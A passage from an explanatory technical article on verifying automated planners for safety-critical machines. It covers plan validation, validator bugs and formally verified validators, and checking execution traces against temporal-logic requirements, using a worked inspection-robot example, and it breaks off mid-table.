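# Verifying planners in safety-critical physical systems: what checking plans and execution traces can and cannot establish

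## What is being verified: a plan, a run, a planner or a whole machine?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can work out a course of action. The program receives a description of the situation, the possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020) traces the subject back to the 1970s. STRIPS, one of the best-known early planning programs, served a robot that navigated and rearranged objects. Planning software has since been used in space missions, search and rescue, and logistics. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) classes such uses as safety-critical because a failure could be catastrophic.

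To verify something is to show that it meets its stated requirements. *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes this from validation, which asks whether the models capture what the human experts know and want. Checking a single plan against a model is usually called plan validation, though by this distinction it is verification. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) examined 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that apply mathematically rigorous methods to robots. Of these, 130 use model checking, which automatically searches all behaviours of a model for one that violates a requirement, and 24 use runtime verification, which checks a system's behaviour as it runs. Despite this work, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) still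 describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

"Verified" can mean that an engineer has checked one plan, the log of one run, or the program that makes the plans. Each of these checks leaves most of the machine unexamined.

### The parts of a planning system

An invented inspection robot, small enough to work through by hand, will serve as the running example. It starts at a dock with a charge of 10. It must inspect two sites, B and C, and return to the dock. It has three kinds of action:

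| Action | What it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Move between any two of dock, B and C | Charge of at least 3 | The robot's location; charge drops by 3 |
| Inspect the site where the robot stands | Robot at B or C; charge of at least 1 | The site now counts as inspected; charge drops by 1 |
| Recharge | Robot at the dock | Charge returns to 10 |

The table does not include the rule that the charge must never fall below 2 away from the dock, and none of the three actions enforces it. A robot that drives from the dock to B, on to C and back to B arrives with charges of 7, 4 and 1. It had enough charge for each move, but the last one broke the rule.

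The table is most of a domain model, the formal description of possible states and actions that a planner uses. Planning researchers call the middle column an action's preconditions and the right-hand column its effects. Many of them write both in a shared language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). People write these models and can make mistakes in them. Shrinah and Eder list models that are inconsistent, incomplete or inaccurate. If a real move over carpet costs 4 but the table has 3, every calculation of the remaining charge will be too high. If the model is too strict, the planner may find no plan even though a good one exists.

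Besides the model, a planner needs a starting state and a goal, which together with the model make up a planning problem. Either can be wrong while the model is right. A goal of "inspect B and C", with the return left out, would allow a plan that leaves the robot at C. The starting state can also be wrong, especially when software supplies it. Remote Agent, the experimental control software that NASA flew on its Deep Space 1 spacecraft in 1999, had a component called the mission manager that combined goals from a long-range mission profile with a projection of the spacecraft's state, as Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*. If the projection was wrong, the planner would produce a sensible plan for a situation that the spacecraft was not in.

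The planner is the program that takes a model, a starting state and a goal and returns a plan. It is ordinary software, often large and tuned for speed. Hill and colleagues point out that even well-understood planning algorithms have produced incorrect plans, and that as of 2020 nobody had fully verified a mainstream planner.

A planner outputs a plan, a sequence of actions that should lead from the starting state to the goal. The plan may include timings or branches, and Remote Agent's plans had activities that ran in parallel. Some planners instead return a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. A plan can be entirely correct in the model and still be brittle, as Cesta and colleagues put it, when disturbances occur that nobody could model in advance.

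The executive is the software that carries out the plan by commanding the machine and reacting to events. *Verification and validation meet planning and scheduling* (Bensalem, Havelund and Orlandini, 2014) notes that planning systems typically include such an engine, along with one for monitoring. Remote Agent's executive broke high-level activities into primitive commands and monitored their progress. If a task failed, it could try another method or request a recovery action. If nothing worked, it aborted the plan, tried to bring the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan. Checking the plan does not check the executive's code, which has bugs of its own.

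The planner and the executive also use different models, which can disagree. The opening chapter of Nau's (2025) *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning* separates descriptive models, which predict what an action will do, from operational models, which specify how to perform it. The planner uses descriptive models, and the acting software uses operational ones. For example, a descriptive model might state that moving to B reduces the charge by 3, while an operational model specifies how fast to turn the wheels and what to do about a closed door.

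A monitor is a program that checks a record of the machine's behaviour against a requirement, during the run or afterwards. Remote Agent's engineers also used the word for a simpler component that filtered the spacecraft's data streams into abstract properties. Both kinds are only as reliable as the data they receive. If the robot's charge gauge reads one unit high, the robot can be at B with a charge of 1 while the monitor receives a reading of 2 and reports no violation.

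The last thing to verify is the physical machine, with its slipping wheels and ageing battery, operating in corridors where people leave boxes. Designers can sometimes control the surroundings. Nau gives the example of warehouse robots that follow bar-code stickers on the floor, in a building laid out so that their actions have predictable results. Most environments are less predictable. A later chapter of the same course, listed as University of Maryland's *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning*, accepts that simple planning models will make prediction errors, and describes this as tolerable if the errors are infrequent and have no severe consequences. Errors in a safety-critical system can have severe consequences, so the second condition fails.

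### States, traces and requirements

A state describes everything the model tracks at one moment. The robot's state consists of its location, its charge and which sites it has inspected, for example "at the dock, charge 10, nothing inspected". The colour of the floor is not part of any state because the model does not include it.

Write *s* for a state and *a* for an action whose preconditions hold in *s*. The model then determines a next state, usually written γ(*s*, *a*). With *s* as the robot's starting state and *a* as the move to B, γ(*s*, *a*) is "at B, charge 7, nothing inspected". Repeating the step gives an execution trace, the sequence of states and actions from one run:

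*s*₀, *a*₁, *s*₁, *a*₂, *s*₂, …

A trace of this form can be predicted by applying γ to a plan or recorded by logging the machine. The charge values in a recorded trace are gauge readings. If crossing the carpet uses more charge than expected, the predicted trace has a charge of 7 after the first move and the recorded one has 6.

A requirement is a precise statement that a trace either satisfies or violates. Engineers often write requirements in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as G ("at every point from now on") and F ("at some point from now on"). The robot's charge rule becomes G(away from dock → charge ≥ 2).

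That rule is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Shrinah and Eder use an even simpler one for a model of a microwave oven, G(¬Error), meaning that the oven never enters its error state. By definition, any violation of a safety property shows up in a finite stretch of trace. Once the robot has stood at B with a charge of 1, the trace has violated the rule, and nothing the robot does later can change that.

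A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite trace can violate it. Cesta and colleagues give one for a planner they built for the European Space Agency's Mars Express orbiter: whenever the spacecraft performs a science activity, it must eventually communicate with Earth. A log that ends a week after an observation with nothing sent does not violate this property, because the spacecraft might transmit in the next minute. Similarly, a log that ends with the robot at B and a charge of 1 does not violate "the robot eventually returns to the dock". The table shows that the robot has too little charge to move again, but the log alone does not establish that, and someone might carry the robot back. Adding a deadline, as in "back at the dock within an hour", makes the requirement a safety property, because one hour's log is enough to violate it.

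Flight software has requirements of both kinds. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues studied the executive of Remote Agent in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A task in the executive had to lock any condition it was meant to bring about, such as a camera being on, so that no other task would work against it. They checked that a task releases all its locks before it terminates, which a finite trace can violate at the moment the task ends. They also checked the liveness property that whenever a locked condition breaks, every task that relies on it is eventually terminated.

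### Five claims

With these terms, we can say exactly what someone has verified. Each of the five claims below is broader than the one before, and most disputes about whether a planning system "is verified" depend on which claim the speaker means.

| Claim | What it ranges over | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| This plan is valid in the model | One plan, one starting state, one goal | This list of actions is executable from the dock at charge 10 and ends there with B and C inspected |
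| This recorded run met the requirement | One logged trace | In Tuesday's log, no reading away from the dock is below 2 |
| Every plan from this model is safe | All plans the model allows for the stated starting states and goals | No plan for the mission takes the charge below 2 away from the dock |
| This planner always answers correctly | All planning problems the program accepts | For any map, costs, charge and goal, the program returns a valid plan, or reports that there is none only when that is true |
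| This machine is safe in its surroundings | All physical behaviour in all circumstances of use | The real robot does no harm, with a worn battery, on a wet floor, with people about |

These four kinds of verification are not nested. A plan is a prediction and a run is a record, so verifying one does not verify the other. A robot can perform badly on heavy carpet even with a valid plan, and it can succeed with a plan that is invalid under the model if real moves happen to use 2 units instead of the 3 specified there.

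Shrinah and Eder state the first claim exactly. A planning problem is a triple (*D*, *s*₀, *g*) of domain model, starting state and goal. A plan solves it if its actions, applied in order from *s*₀, produce a sequence of states, the last of which satisfies *g*. This definition contains no safety requirement, so the charge rule is checked only if someone writes it into the model or the goal, or tests the resulting states against it separately.

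"Every plan from this model" should cover only the action sequences that reach the goal, a point on which Shrinah and Eder disagree with earlier work. In their microwave model, starting the oven too early leads to the error state, and a model checker searching for any sequence that violates G(¬Error) will return that one. A planner given the goal of heating food would not return it, because it does not reach the goal, and the proper plan (close the door, then start the oven) is free of errors. Treating the first sequence as a fault in the model could lead a designer to forbid actions that other plans need. The robot's drive to B, C and back to B is a similar case. It leaves the robot stuck with a charge of 1, so no plan that brings the robot home can begin that way.

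Their remedy is to check only sequences that achieve a given goal. They acknowledge that this narrows the claim, since the verdict holds only for one starting state and one goal, and only for planners that leave out superfluous actions. They add that the other methods are not fully general either, since those also need a specific starting state. In operation, when an executive abandons a plan halfway and requests a new one, the new problem has a different starting state. A verdict about missions that begin at the dock with a charge of 10 does not cover one that begins at B with a charge of 4.

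The fourth claim concerns the program rather than the model, and has two parts, soundness and completeness. *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions* (2011) defines a planning algorithm as sound if it generates only plans that are guaranteed to achieve their goals, and complete if it is guaranteed to generate a plan whenever a successful one exists. A robot planner that did not subtract the energy used by inspections would be unsound, because it would eventually return a plan that needs more energy than the battery holds. A planner that answered "no plan exists" to every problem would be sound, since it never returns a bad plan, but incomplete.

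A planner is sound only relative to a model and a goal. If the robot must keep out of site B while people are working there, but nobody has written this rule into the model or the goal, even a flawless planner may send it in. So the fourth claim does not establish the third. The third does not establish the fourth either, because it assumes the planner is sound and covers only what such a planner could return. Hill and colleagues object to the habit of verifying domain models and plans by separate methods for much this reason, since checking only one of them can leave errors undetected.

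The fifth claim is the one that the public and the regulator care about. The first, third and fourth are mathematical statements about formal objects, and the second is about a finite log. The fifth covers "all circumstances of use", which has no formal definition, so somebody has to decide what to include and may decide wrongly. Farrell and colleagues describe a system for removing space debris in which a robotic arm must choose where to grasp an object, take hold of it and pull it in without a collision. Engineers wrote 20 requirements and tried the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. Hardware limitations caused problems for some requirements that had appeared to hold in simulation. Software can also make the fifth claim false. The executive on Deep Space 1 deadlocked in flight because of a timing fault that had not appeared in over 300 hours of system-level testing. The fifth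 claim can hold without the fourth, because a machine with an unreliable planner can still be safe if something else on board reliably keeps bad plans from doing harm.

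## How is a single plan checked, and when is that cheap?

The claim that one plan is valid in the model is the narrowest of the five and the easiest to establish. The checker only has to work through the listed actions in order and compute what the model predicts after each one, without finding a plan or comparing it with alternatives. The procedure is the same whether a search program, a person or a language model wrote the plan.

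### Replaying the plan

A program that does this is a plan validator. It takes the domain model, the starting state *s*₀, the goal and the plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, and follows these steps:

1. Make *s*₀ the current state.
2. Take the next action in the plan and test its preconditions in the current state. If one fails, stop and report that the plan is invalid at this action.
3. Apply the action's effects. The result is the new current state.
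4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no actions are left.
5. Test the goal in the final state. The plan is valid if the goal holds there.

Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification*, give the exact rule for classical planning, the simplest kind, in which a state is a set of facts. Each action *a* has a set of preconditions prec(*a*), a set add(*a*) of facts that it makes true and a set del(*a*) of facts that it makes false. The action is applicable in state *s* if prec(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the next state is

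γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

When the inspection robot drives from the dock to B, the validator deletes "robot at dock" and adds "robot at B". The charge is a number, so the validator subtracts 3 from it.

The obvious plan for the robot has five actions: drive to B, inspect, drive to C, inspect, drive to the dock. The charge starts at 10 and falls to 7, 6, 3 and 2. The fifth action needs a charge of 3, so the validator stops there and reports the plan as invalid. A longer plan goes back to the dock between the two sites:

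| Step | Action | Charge needed | Charge before | Charge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move from dock to B | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | Inspect B | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | Move from B to dock | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | Recharge | none | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | Move from dock to C | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 6 | Inspect C | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 7 | Move from C to dock | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Every precondition holds, and in the final state the robot is at the dock with both sites inspected. The plan is valid.

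If no action has more than *k* preconditions and effects together, the validator looks up or changes at most *k* items for each action. Checking a plan of *n* actions therefore takes at most *n* × *k* operations, plus one pass over the goal, so the time needed grows roughly in proportion to the plan's length.

This calculation does not use the size of the state space. The robot's model has 3 locations, 11 charge levels and 4 combinations of inspected sites, which makes 132 states, and the seven-action plan passes through 8 of them. With 50 sites and the same charge levels, there would be 51 locations and 2⁵⁰ combinations of inspected sites, or about 6 × 10¹⁷ states. The robot would still need four actions per site (drive out, inspect, drive back, recharge), except that it could skip the last recharge, so the plan would have 199 actions. The planner might have to search a large part of the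 state space to find this plan, but the validator would compute only 199 new states to check it.

Most models describe actions with variables, as in "move from *x* to *y*". Lin and colleagues note that writing out every combination of values can make a model exponentially larger. The validator avoids this by filling in the variables only for the actions in the plan. Checking a classical plan therefore takes polynomial time with or without variables, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. But the input includes the plan, and some problems have only very long plans. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 64 discs needs 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, far too many to replay. If the planner answers that no plan exists, there is nothing to replay, so that answer needs a different kind of evidence.

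### Time, continuous change and events

Real actions take time and overlap. The best-known validator for plans with such actions is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). Howey, Long and Fox built it to check the several thousand plans produced by entrants in the third International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs. They later extended it for work on space operations, where people wrote many of the plans by hand. When a plan fails, VAL can also report what would have to be different. For the robot's five-action plan, it would report that the charge is 2 at the fifth action and must be at least 3. It generally does not identify which actions would achieve that.

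A durative action is one that takes time. It has conditions and effects at its start and its end, and it may have an invariant, a condition that must hold throughout. VAL splits a durative action into an instantaneous start action and an instantaneous end action, and inserts checks of the invariant between them. If an inspection takes ten minutes and needs the lights on throughout, a plan that switches them off in the sixth minute fails at an inserted check. A plan with *n* durative actions has at most 2*n* start and end points, with at most *n* invariants to check between neighbouring points, so in the worst case the work grows with the square of the plan's length. When two actions start or end at the same moment, the plan gives no order for them, so VAL requires that they do not interfere. For example, one may not change a fact that the other tests.

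Continuous change is harder to check. A durative action in VAL can set the rate at which a quantity changes, and the rates add up when several actions affect the same quantity. A rate may depend on other changing quantities, so VAL has to solve a system of differential equations. Howey and colleagues prove that the solutions are polynomials in time if the rates involve only basic arithmetic, without division by a changing quantity, and no quantity's rate depends on itself, even indirectly. A car with constant acceleration meets this condition, but a battery that charges more slowly as it fills has a charge that follows an exponential curve. VAL handles polynomials and some exponentials.

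Even when the curve is known, checking an invariant only at the ends of an interval is not enough. A straight line that is above zero at both ends is above zero in between, but a curve may dip below it. Howey and colleagues give the example *t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 > 0 for *t* between 0 and 3. The expression is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at *t* = 1. VAL therefore looks for the points where the curve crosses zero. The practical case was the battery of the Mars lander Beagle 2, which drew solar power while several activities drained it. VAL could show the intervals in which a plan would take the charge below its permitted minimum. Some invariants are too complex for VAL to verify, and the tool's web page, *VAL*, lists an option to assume that they hold, in which case a plan can count as valid even though VAL has not checked those conditions.

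Some changes do not appear in the plan. If someone leaves a tap running, the bath overflows, even though the plan contains no action for this. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2006) presents PDDL+, an extension of the planning language that can describe such events and the processes behind them. The paper defines the meaning of PDDL+ by translating it into hybrid automata, state machines whose quantities change continuously between jumps.

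*Validating Plans with Exogenous Events* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) explains how VAL handles events. An event occurs when its condition becomes true, and it cannot occur again until the condition has become false and then true again. Between two planned actions, VAL computes when each event's condition would first become true and takes the earliest time. It checks the invariants up to that time, applies the event's effects, and repeats the computation, since the event may have changed what happens next. One example plan drains a tank that must not run dry. The plan opens the valve, increases the flow and later reduces it. If the reduction starts at time 86, the tank runs dry before the flow stops. Starting the reduction a little earlier prevents this.

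This takes more work than a plain replay because VAL must consider events that the plan doesn't list. A section of Fox and Long's work, *Expressive Power of PDDL+*, compares a PDDL+ plan with one in the earlier language, which would have to spell out every such change. The validator of a PDDL+ plan has to reconstruct those changes. An explosion event that needs a kitchen with a gas leak and a lit match has 1,810 possible instances if there are 5 kitchens and 362 matches. An event with four parameters and 25 possible values for each has 390,625. VAL reduces the work by testing only events that involve something that has just changed. If infinitely many events occur in a finite time, as in a model of a ball that makes ever smaller and quicker bounces, VAL either fails unpredictably or never stops.

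### Why numerical tolerance matters

In the robot's first model, every number is a small integer and the verdict is exact. With real-valued times, the verdict can depend on a setting in the validator. VAL treats two actions as simultaneous if their start times differ by less than a tolerance, which is 0.01 by default. If a plan unlocks a door and opens it 0.005 time units later, VAL by default treats the two actions as simultaneous and rejects the plan because they interfere. With a tolerance of 0.001, it accepts the same plan. The tolerance represents the shortest time in which the executive can respond, so a user who keeps the default is assuming that this time is 0.01 units.

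Events are a second source of error. VAL computes the time of an event by finding where a curve crosses a threshold, but only to limited accuracy. If two events fall very close together, VAL may process them in the wrong order, which Howey and colleagues call unavoidable. If a curve only touches the threshold, a tiny error determines whether the event happens. The rest of the predicted trace may then be quite different, because one event can trigger others. Howey and colleagues advise writing models in which such near-ties do not arise.

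A plan can pass validation with a sensible tolerance and still rely on timing that the machine cannot achieve. *Exploration of the Robustness of Plans* (Fox, Howey and Long, 2006) therefore distinguishes validity in the domain model from robustness, which is validity under an execution model that allows for small variations when the plan runs. The paper tests robustness statistically, by validating randomly sampled plans close to the original. This takes the computation of a single check multiplied by the number of samples.

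They found that the answer depends on what "close" means, and that the right definition depends on how the executive carries out the plan. An executive that starts every action by the clock may be a second late with one action and on time with the next, so the test should shift each start separately. If the executive starts each action when the previous one ends, delays add up, and ten delays of one second make the last action ten seconds late. A plan might survive the first kind of disturbance and fail under the second, so testing it with the wrong kind doesn't show whether it will work on the executive that will run it.

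### Who checks the checker?

Validators can have bugs too. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports bugs in two validators, VAL and INVAL. Patrik Haslum wrote INVAL in Common Lisp to stay close to the definition of the planning language. VAL treated P(OA, OB) and P(O, AOB) as the same fact, apparently because the names run together into the same letters, and Abdulaziz and Lammich used this to construct incorrect plans that VAL accepted. VAL also rejected some valid plans containing an action without preconditions. With its type checker switched on, INVAL ran forever on models with circular type dependencies. None of these bugs had shown up on the standard competition problems.

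Abdulaziz and Lammich built an alternative using Isabelle/HOL, a program in which people write mathematical definitions and proofs and a small core checks every proof step. They first defined what makes a plan valid. An empty plan leads from state *M* to state *M*′ exactly when the two are the same. A plan that begins with action α leads from *M* to *M*′ exactly when *M* satisfies α's preconditions and the remaining actions lead from the state after α to *M*′. This definition expresses the replay procedure mathematically. It takes 50 lines, including the rules for well-formed actions, while the corresponding code takes 163 lines in INVAL and 224 in VAL.

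A short definition is easier to read, but it may be wrong, so they proved some theorems about it as a sanity check. One shows that a well-typed plan cannot produce a malformed state. They then wrote a faster algorithm with efficient data structures, proved that it accepts a plan if and only if the plan is valid by the definition, and used Isabelle to generate the program.

They ran all three validators on plans from past competitions. The longest time for any one plan, in seconds, was as follows in three of the problem families:

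| Problem family | VAL | INVAL | Verified validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0.048 | 0.360 | 0.024 |
| Visitall | 0.528 | 50.992 | 1.304 |
| Nomystery | 0.628 | 49.916 | 4.992 |

The verified program was much faster than INVAL in every family and roughly as fast as VAL, which crashed on 111 plans that the other two validators accepted. Other verified programs are often much slower than their unverified counterparts. Abdulaziz and Lammich mention a verified model checker about 400 times slower than Spin, a standard unverified one.

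The proof does not cover the parser that reads the files or the code that displays the result, so if the parser misread the model, the verdict would be correct but for the wrong problem. The supported part of the language is also small and has no changing numerical quantities, so the robot's charge would have to be written as eleven separate facts, one for each level from 0 to 10.

Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, extended the approach to durative actions. They also draw attention to ambiguities in the planning language. For example, a modeller can declare that an object has "either" of two types, and people disagree about where such an object may be used. Suppose a passage is declared as either a corridor or a ramp. Abdulaziz and Koller follow the strict reading, under which the robot may use an action meant for corridors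 there only if that action also accepts ramps. A more lenient validator could accept a plan that theirs rejects, even if neither program has a bug.

They also removed the fixed tolerance. Fox and Long had argued that a validator must accept some tolerance in numerical conditions, including those on time. The verified validator instead calculates with exact fractions and requires only that interfering actions be some non-zero time apart. In tests on problems from the 2014 competition, it agreed with VAL on every plan. It was consistently slower but never took more than one second per plan.

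Exact fractions are enough for representing the start and end times of actions, but not for solving differential equations. Rounding matters most in the parts of VAL that handle continuous change and events. Abdulaziz, Schäffeler and colleagues' list of verified planning tools, which has entries up to 2025, includes no validator for either.

### Hierarchical plans

In hierarchical planning, the modeller supplies tasks and methods for breaking them down. "Survey the building" might break down into "survey B" and "survey C", and each of these into driving there, inspecting and driving back. The most common form is hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. A valid plan must be executable and must be derivable from the initial tasks using the permitted methods. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) frames verification as deciding whether the tasks can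 be broken down and then ordered to match the given sequence of actions.

The plan lists only the final actions, so the checker has to find the breakdown that produced them. Behnke, Höller and Biundo proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (2015) that this is NP-complete even for very simple problems. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, although a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. If the planner also outputs the breakdown it used, the check is fast again.

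Lin and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-complete even if the tasks are already single actions with some constraints on their order. The difficulty then comes from repeated actions. For example, the robot may have to inspect B several times, such as before and after a repair, with each inspection having its own place in the order. The plan lists each one only as "inspect B", so the checker has to decide which entry fulfils which task. With 20 such entries, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match them. If no action occurred twice, only one match would be possible.

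If the order of all tasks is fixed, checking again takes polynomial time. Each method then replaces a task with a fixed sequence of tasks, as a grammar rule replaces "sentence" with "subject, verb, object", so the checker can use standard parsing algorithms.

Variables make a greater difference here than in classical planning. Lin and colleagues prove that checking a hierarchical plan against a model with variables is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution. Their proof represents the whole state of a classical problem by the parameters of a single task, and each action by a method. Checking whether the given plan can follow from the initial task then requires deciding whether the classical problem is solvable. *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025) establishes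 how hard this case is and identifies restrictions on the methods that make it easier.

### Branching plans

In a branching plan, the actions depend on what the machine observes. A robot might drive to B if the corridor is clear and go to C first if it is not. The checker has to replay every branch, because a plan that works only when the corridor is clear is not valid for a robot that may find it blocked. If the plan is written out as a tree, the computation needed still grows in proportion to the size of the tree. But a tree with 20 yes-or-no observations in a row has 2²⁰ branches, or about a million.

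Planners often avoid such trees by letting branches rejoin or by returning a policy. This makes the plan shorter without reducing the number of possible runs. A checker can save work by checking each state only once, however many runs lead to it, but the amount of work then depends on the number of reachable states, which did not matter for a plain sequence. Plans with loops also need an argument that the loop ends, since a plan like "try the door until it opens" never reaches its goal if the door stays locked.

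### Flexible timeline plans

A timeline plan gives the sequence of values that each part of a machine should take. In a flexible plan, each change of value has an earliest and latest time instead of an exact one, so one plan covers a range of schedules. The executive chooses some of the times, while others depend on physical processes, such as an instrument warming up.

Checking each possible schedule separately would not show that a robot can follow a flexible plan, even if there were time to check them all. Suppose an inspection takes between 8 and 12 minutes, and the robot must request a lift exactly 2 minutes before the inspection ends. Every possible duration has a correct request time, but the robot cannot follow the plan because it must send the request before it knows when the inspection will end. A flexible plan is dynamically controllable if the executive can satisfy every constraint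 while choosing its times based only on what has already happened.

*Analyzing Flexible Timeline-based Plans* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) treats checking a flexible plan as a game between the executive and its environment. It translates the plan and the domain model into timed game automata, which are state machines with clocks in which each move belongs to one of the two players. An extra automaton enters an error state as soon as the run breaks a constraint. The tool UPPAAL-TIGA then searches for a strategy that brings the executive to the end of the plan without an error, whatever the environment does. If there is none, the tool returns a strategy for the environment that makes the plan fail.

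Cesta and colleagues tested this on plans of 3 to 10 days for a simulated spacecraft that observes a planet with up to two scientific instruments, sends data to Earth and carries out maintenance. For a ten-day plan with one instrument, the check took about 0.4 seconds at most. With two instruments, 10 seconds of flexibility and no control over when the instruments' activities ended, it took 8.2 seconds. They regard this as very satisfactory, and it is fast enough for checking a plan on the ground before the spacecraft carries it out. But adding the second instrument made the check about twenty times slower, while going from three days to ten with two instruments made it about three times slower. Every instrument adds another automaton, and the tool may have to consider its states in combination with those of all the others. The tests stopped at two instruments, so they do not establish how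 well the method would work for a spacecraft with ten.

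## How is an execution trace checked against a requirement?

Plan validation does not cover the rule that the robot must have a charge of at least 2 whenever it is away from the dock, so a separate check has to test the trace against that rule. The check works the same way on predicted and recorded traces.

### Writing the requirement

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from statements that are true or false in a single state, such as "away" or "charge ≥ 2". It combines them with "and", "or", "not" and temporal operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually"). On a finite trace, G and F cover the positions from the current one to the last. LTL also has two operators that have not come up so far:

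- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds at a position if ψ holds there or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that one.
- X φ ("next φ") holds at a position if φ holds at the following one.

In the charge rule, G(away → charge ≥ 2), the arrow means "if … then". A requirement that the robot stay out of C until it has inspected B would be (not at C) U (B inspected).

The last position of a finite trace has no successor, so the logic needs a convention for evaluating "next" there. *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic with Past and Bounds* (Kuhtz and Finkbeiner, 2012) uses two versions of "next", one false at the last position and one true there. The finite-trace definition treats the end of the log as the end of the run, which suits a complete plan or a finished mission. Under this definition, "eventually at the dock" is false at the last position of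 a log that ends at B, although such a log does not violate the liveness property described earlier.

LTL can specify the order of events but not the time between them, as *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits. With time in minutes, G(away → F[0,60] dock) means that whenever the robot is away, it must be back at its dock within the next 60 minutes.

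Signal temporal logic (STL) has time limits too, and its basic statements are about numerical signals. In the definition given by *ScenicRules* (2026), a signal *x* assigns a list of numbers to each time *t*, and a basic statement has the form *f*(*x*(*t*)) ≥ 0. For a one-hour mission, the charge rule becomes

G[0,60](away → charge(*t*) − 2 ≥ 0).

This covers every moment of the hour, including the middle of a drive. The LTL version covers only the states listed in the trace.

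### Working backwards through the trace

Consider again the robot that drives from the dock to B, on to C and back to B. The checker splits the charge rule into its subformulas and works out the truth of each one at each position, from the last position to the first:

| Position | State | away | charge ≥ 2 | away → charge ≥ 2 | G(away → charge ≥ 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dock, charge 10 | false | true | true | false |
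| 1 | B, charge 7 | true | true | true | false |
| 2 | C, charge 4 | true | true | true | false |
| 3 | B, charge 1 | true | false | false | false |

G φ holds at a position if φ holds there and G φ holds at the next position. At the last position, G φ holds if φ does. F φ works the same way, with "or" in place of "and". φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds at a position if ψ holds there, or if φ holds there and φ U ψ holds at the next position. Each entry therefore depends only on entries in the same row and the row below, and takes a fixed amount of work to compute. The trace violates the rule because the top right entry is false.

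The table has *n* × *m* entries for a trace with *n* positions and a formula with *m* subformulas. Checking a log of a million states against a requirement with ten subformulas takes about ten million simple steps, however many states the model has. The checker can discard each row once it has computed the one above it.

It is harder to say how much parallel processing could speed this up. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner rewrite the table as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. The circuit for a single temporal operator can be drawn without crossing wires, and fast parallel methods exist for such circuits. The circuit for a whole formula may have crossings, so their algorithm merges neighbouring operators, many at a time, until one circuit without crossings remains. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the formula's size. This puts the problem in the complexity class AC¹(logDCFL), which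 lies within NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly with a reasonable number of processors.

The best known lower bound is the much weaker NC¹, because checking a trace is at least as hard as evaluating an ordinary Boolean expression. *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking* (Bundala and Ouaknine, 2013) leaves this gap open but gives one reason the upper bound is hard to improve. A better algorithm for traces would also evaluate a certain class of planar circuits faster than any known method. The paper also shows that small changes to the logic change the complexity. Removing "until" and the other two-argument temporal operators puts the problem in the lower class AC¹, while adding "exclusive or" makes it P-complete, which means that an efficient parallel algorithm probably does not exist. Someone checking one log on one processor can use the table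 in all of these cases.

Without timing limits, a formula needs a long chain of "next" operators to express "within 60 steps", and expanding nested limits this way can make it enormous. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner avoid the expansion and keep the same upper bound on the complexity of checking for limits that count steps. Bundala and Ouaknine extend the result to all of MTL, with real-valued timestamps and any time interval.

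On a single processor, time bounds mostly add bookkeeping. To evaluate "φ until ψ, between 5 and 10 minutes from now", the checker must find the part of the trace that falls in that window. Both ends of the window move in the same direction as the checker moves through the trace, so it can find all the windows in one sweep. For each position, it also needs to determine how long φ stays true and where ψ next becomes true, and it can precompute both. The work for each operator still grows in proportion to the length of the trace.

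### From true or false to a margin

A robot that reaches B with a charge of 2 satisfies the rule, and so does one that arrives with 9. A robustness margin distinguishes them. It is positive if the trace satisfies the requirement and negative if the trace violates it, and its size measures how far the trace is from the boundary. The rules for computing it replace "and" with a minimum and "or" with a maximum:

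| Formula | Margin at a given position |
|---|---|
| charge ≥ 2 | charge − 2 |
| not φ | The margin of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two margins |
| G φ | The smallest margin of φ from here on |
| F φ | The largest margin of φ from here on |
| φ U ψ | For each position where ψ might hold, the smallest of ψ's margin there and φ's margins before it; then the largest of these results |

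A plain fact such as "away" can have a margin of +∞ when true and −∞ when false. The charge rule means "not away, or charge ≥ 2". Its margin is therefore +∞ at the dock and charge − 2 everywhere else. For the valid seven-action plan from the previous section, this gives:

| After step | Location | Charge if a move costs 3 | Margin | Charge if a move costs 4 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Dock | 10 | +∞ | 10 | +∞ |
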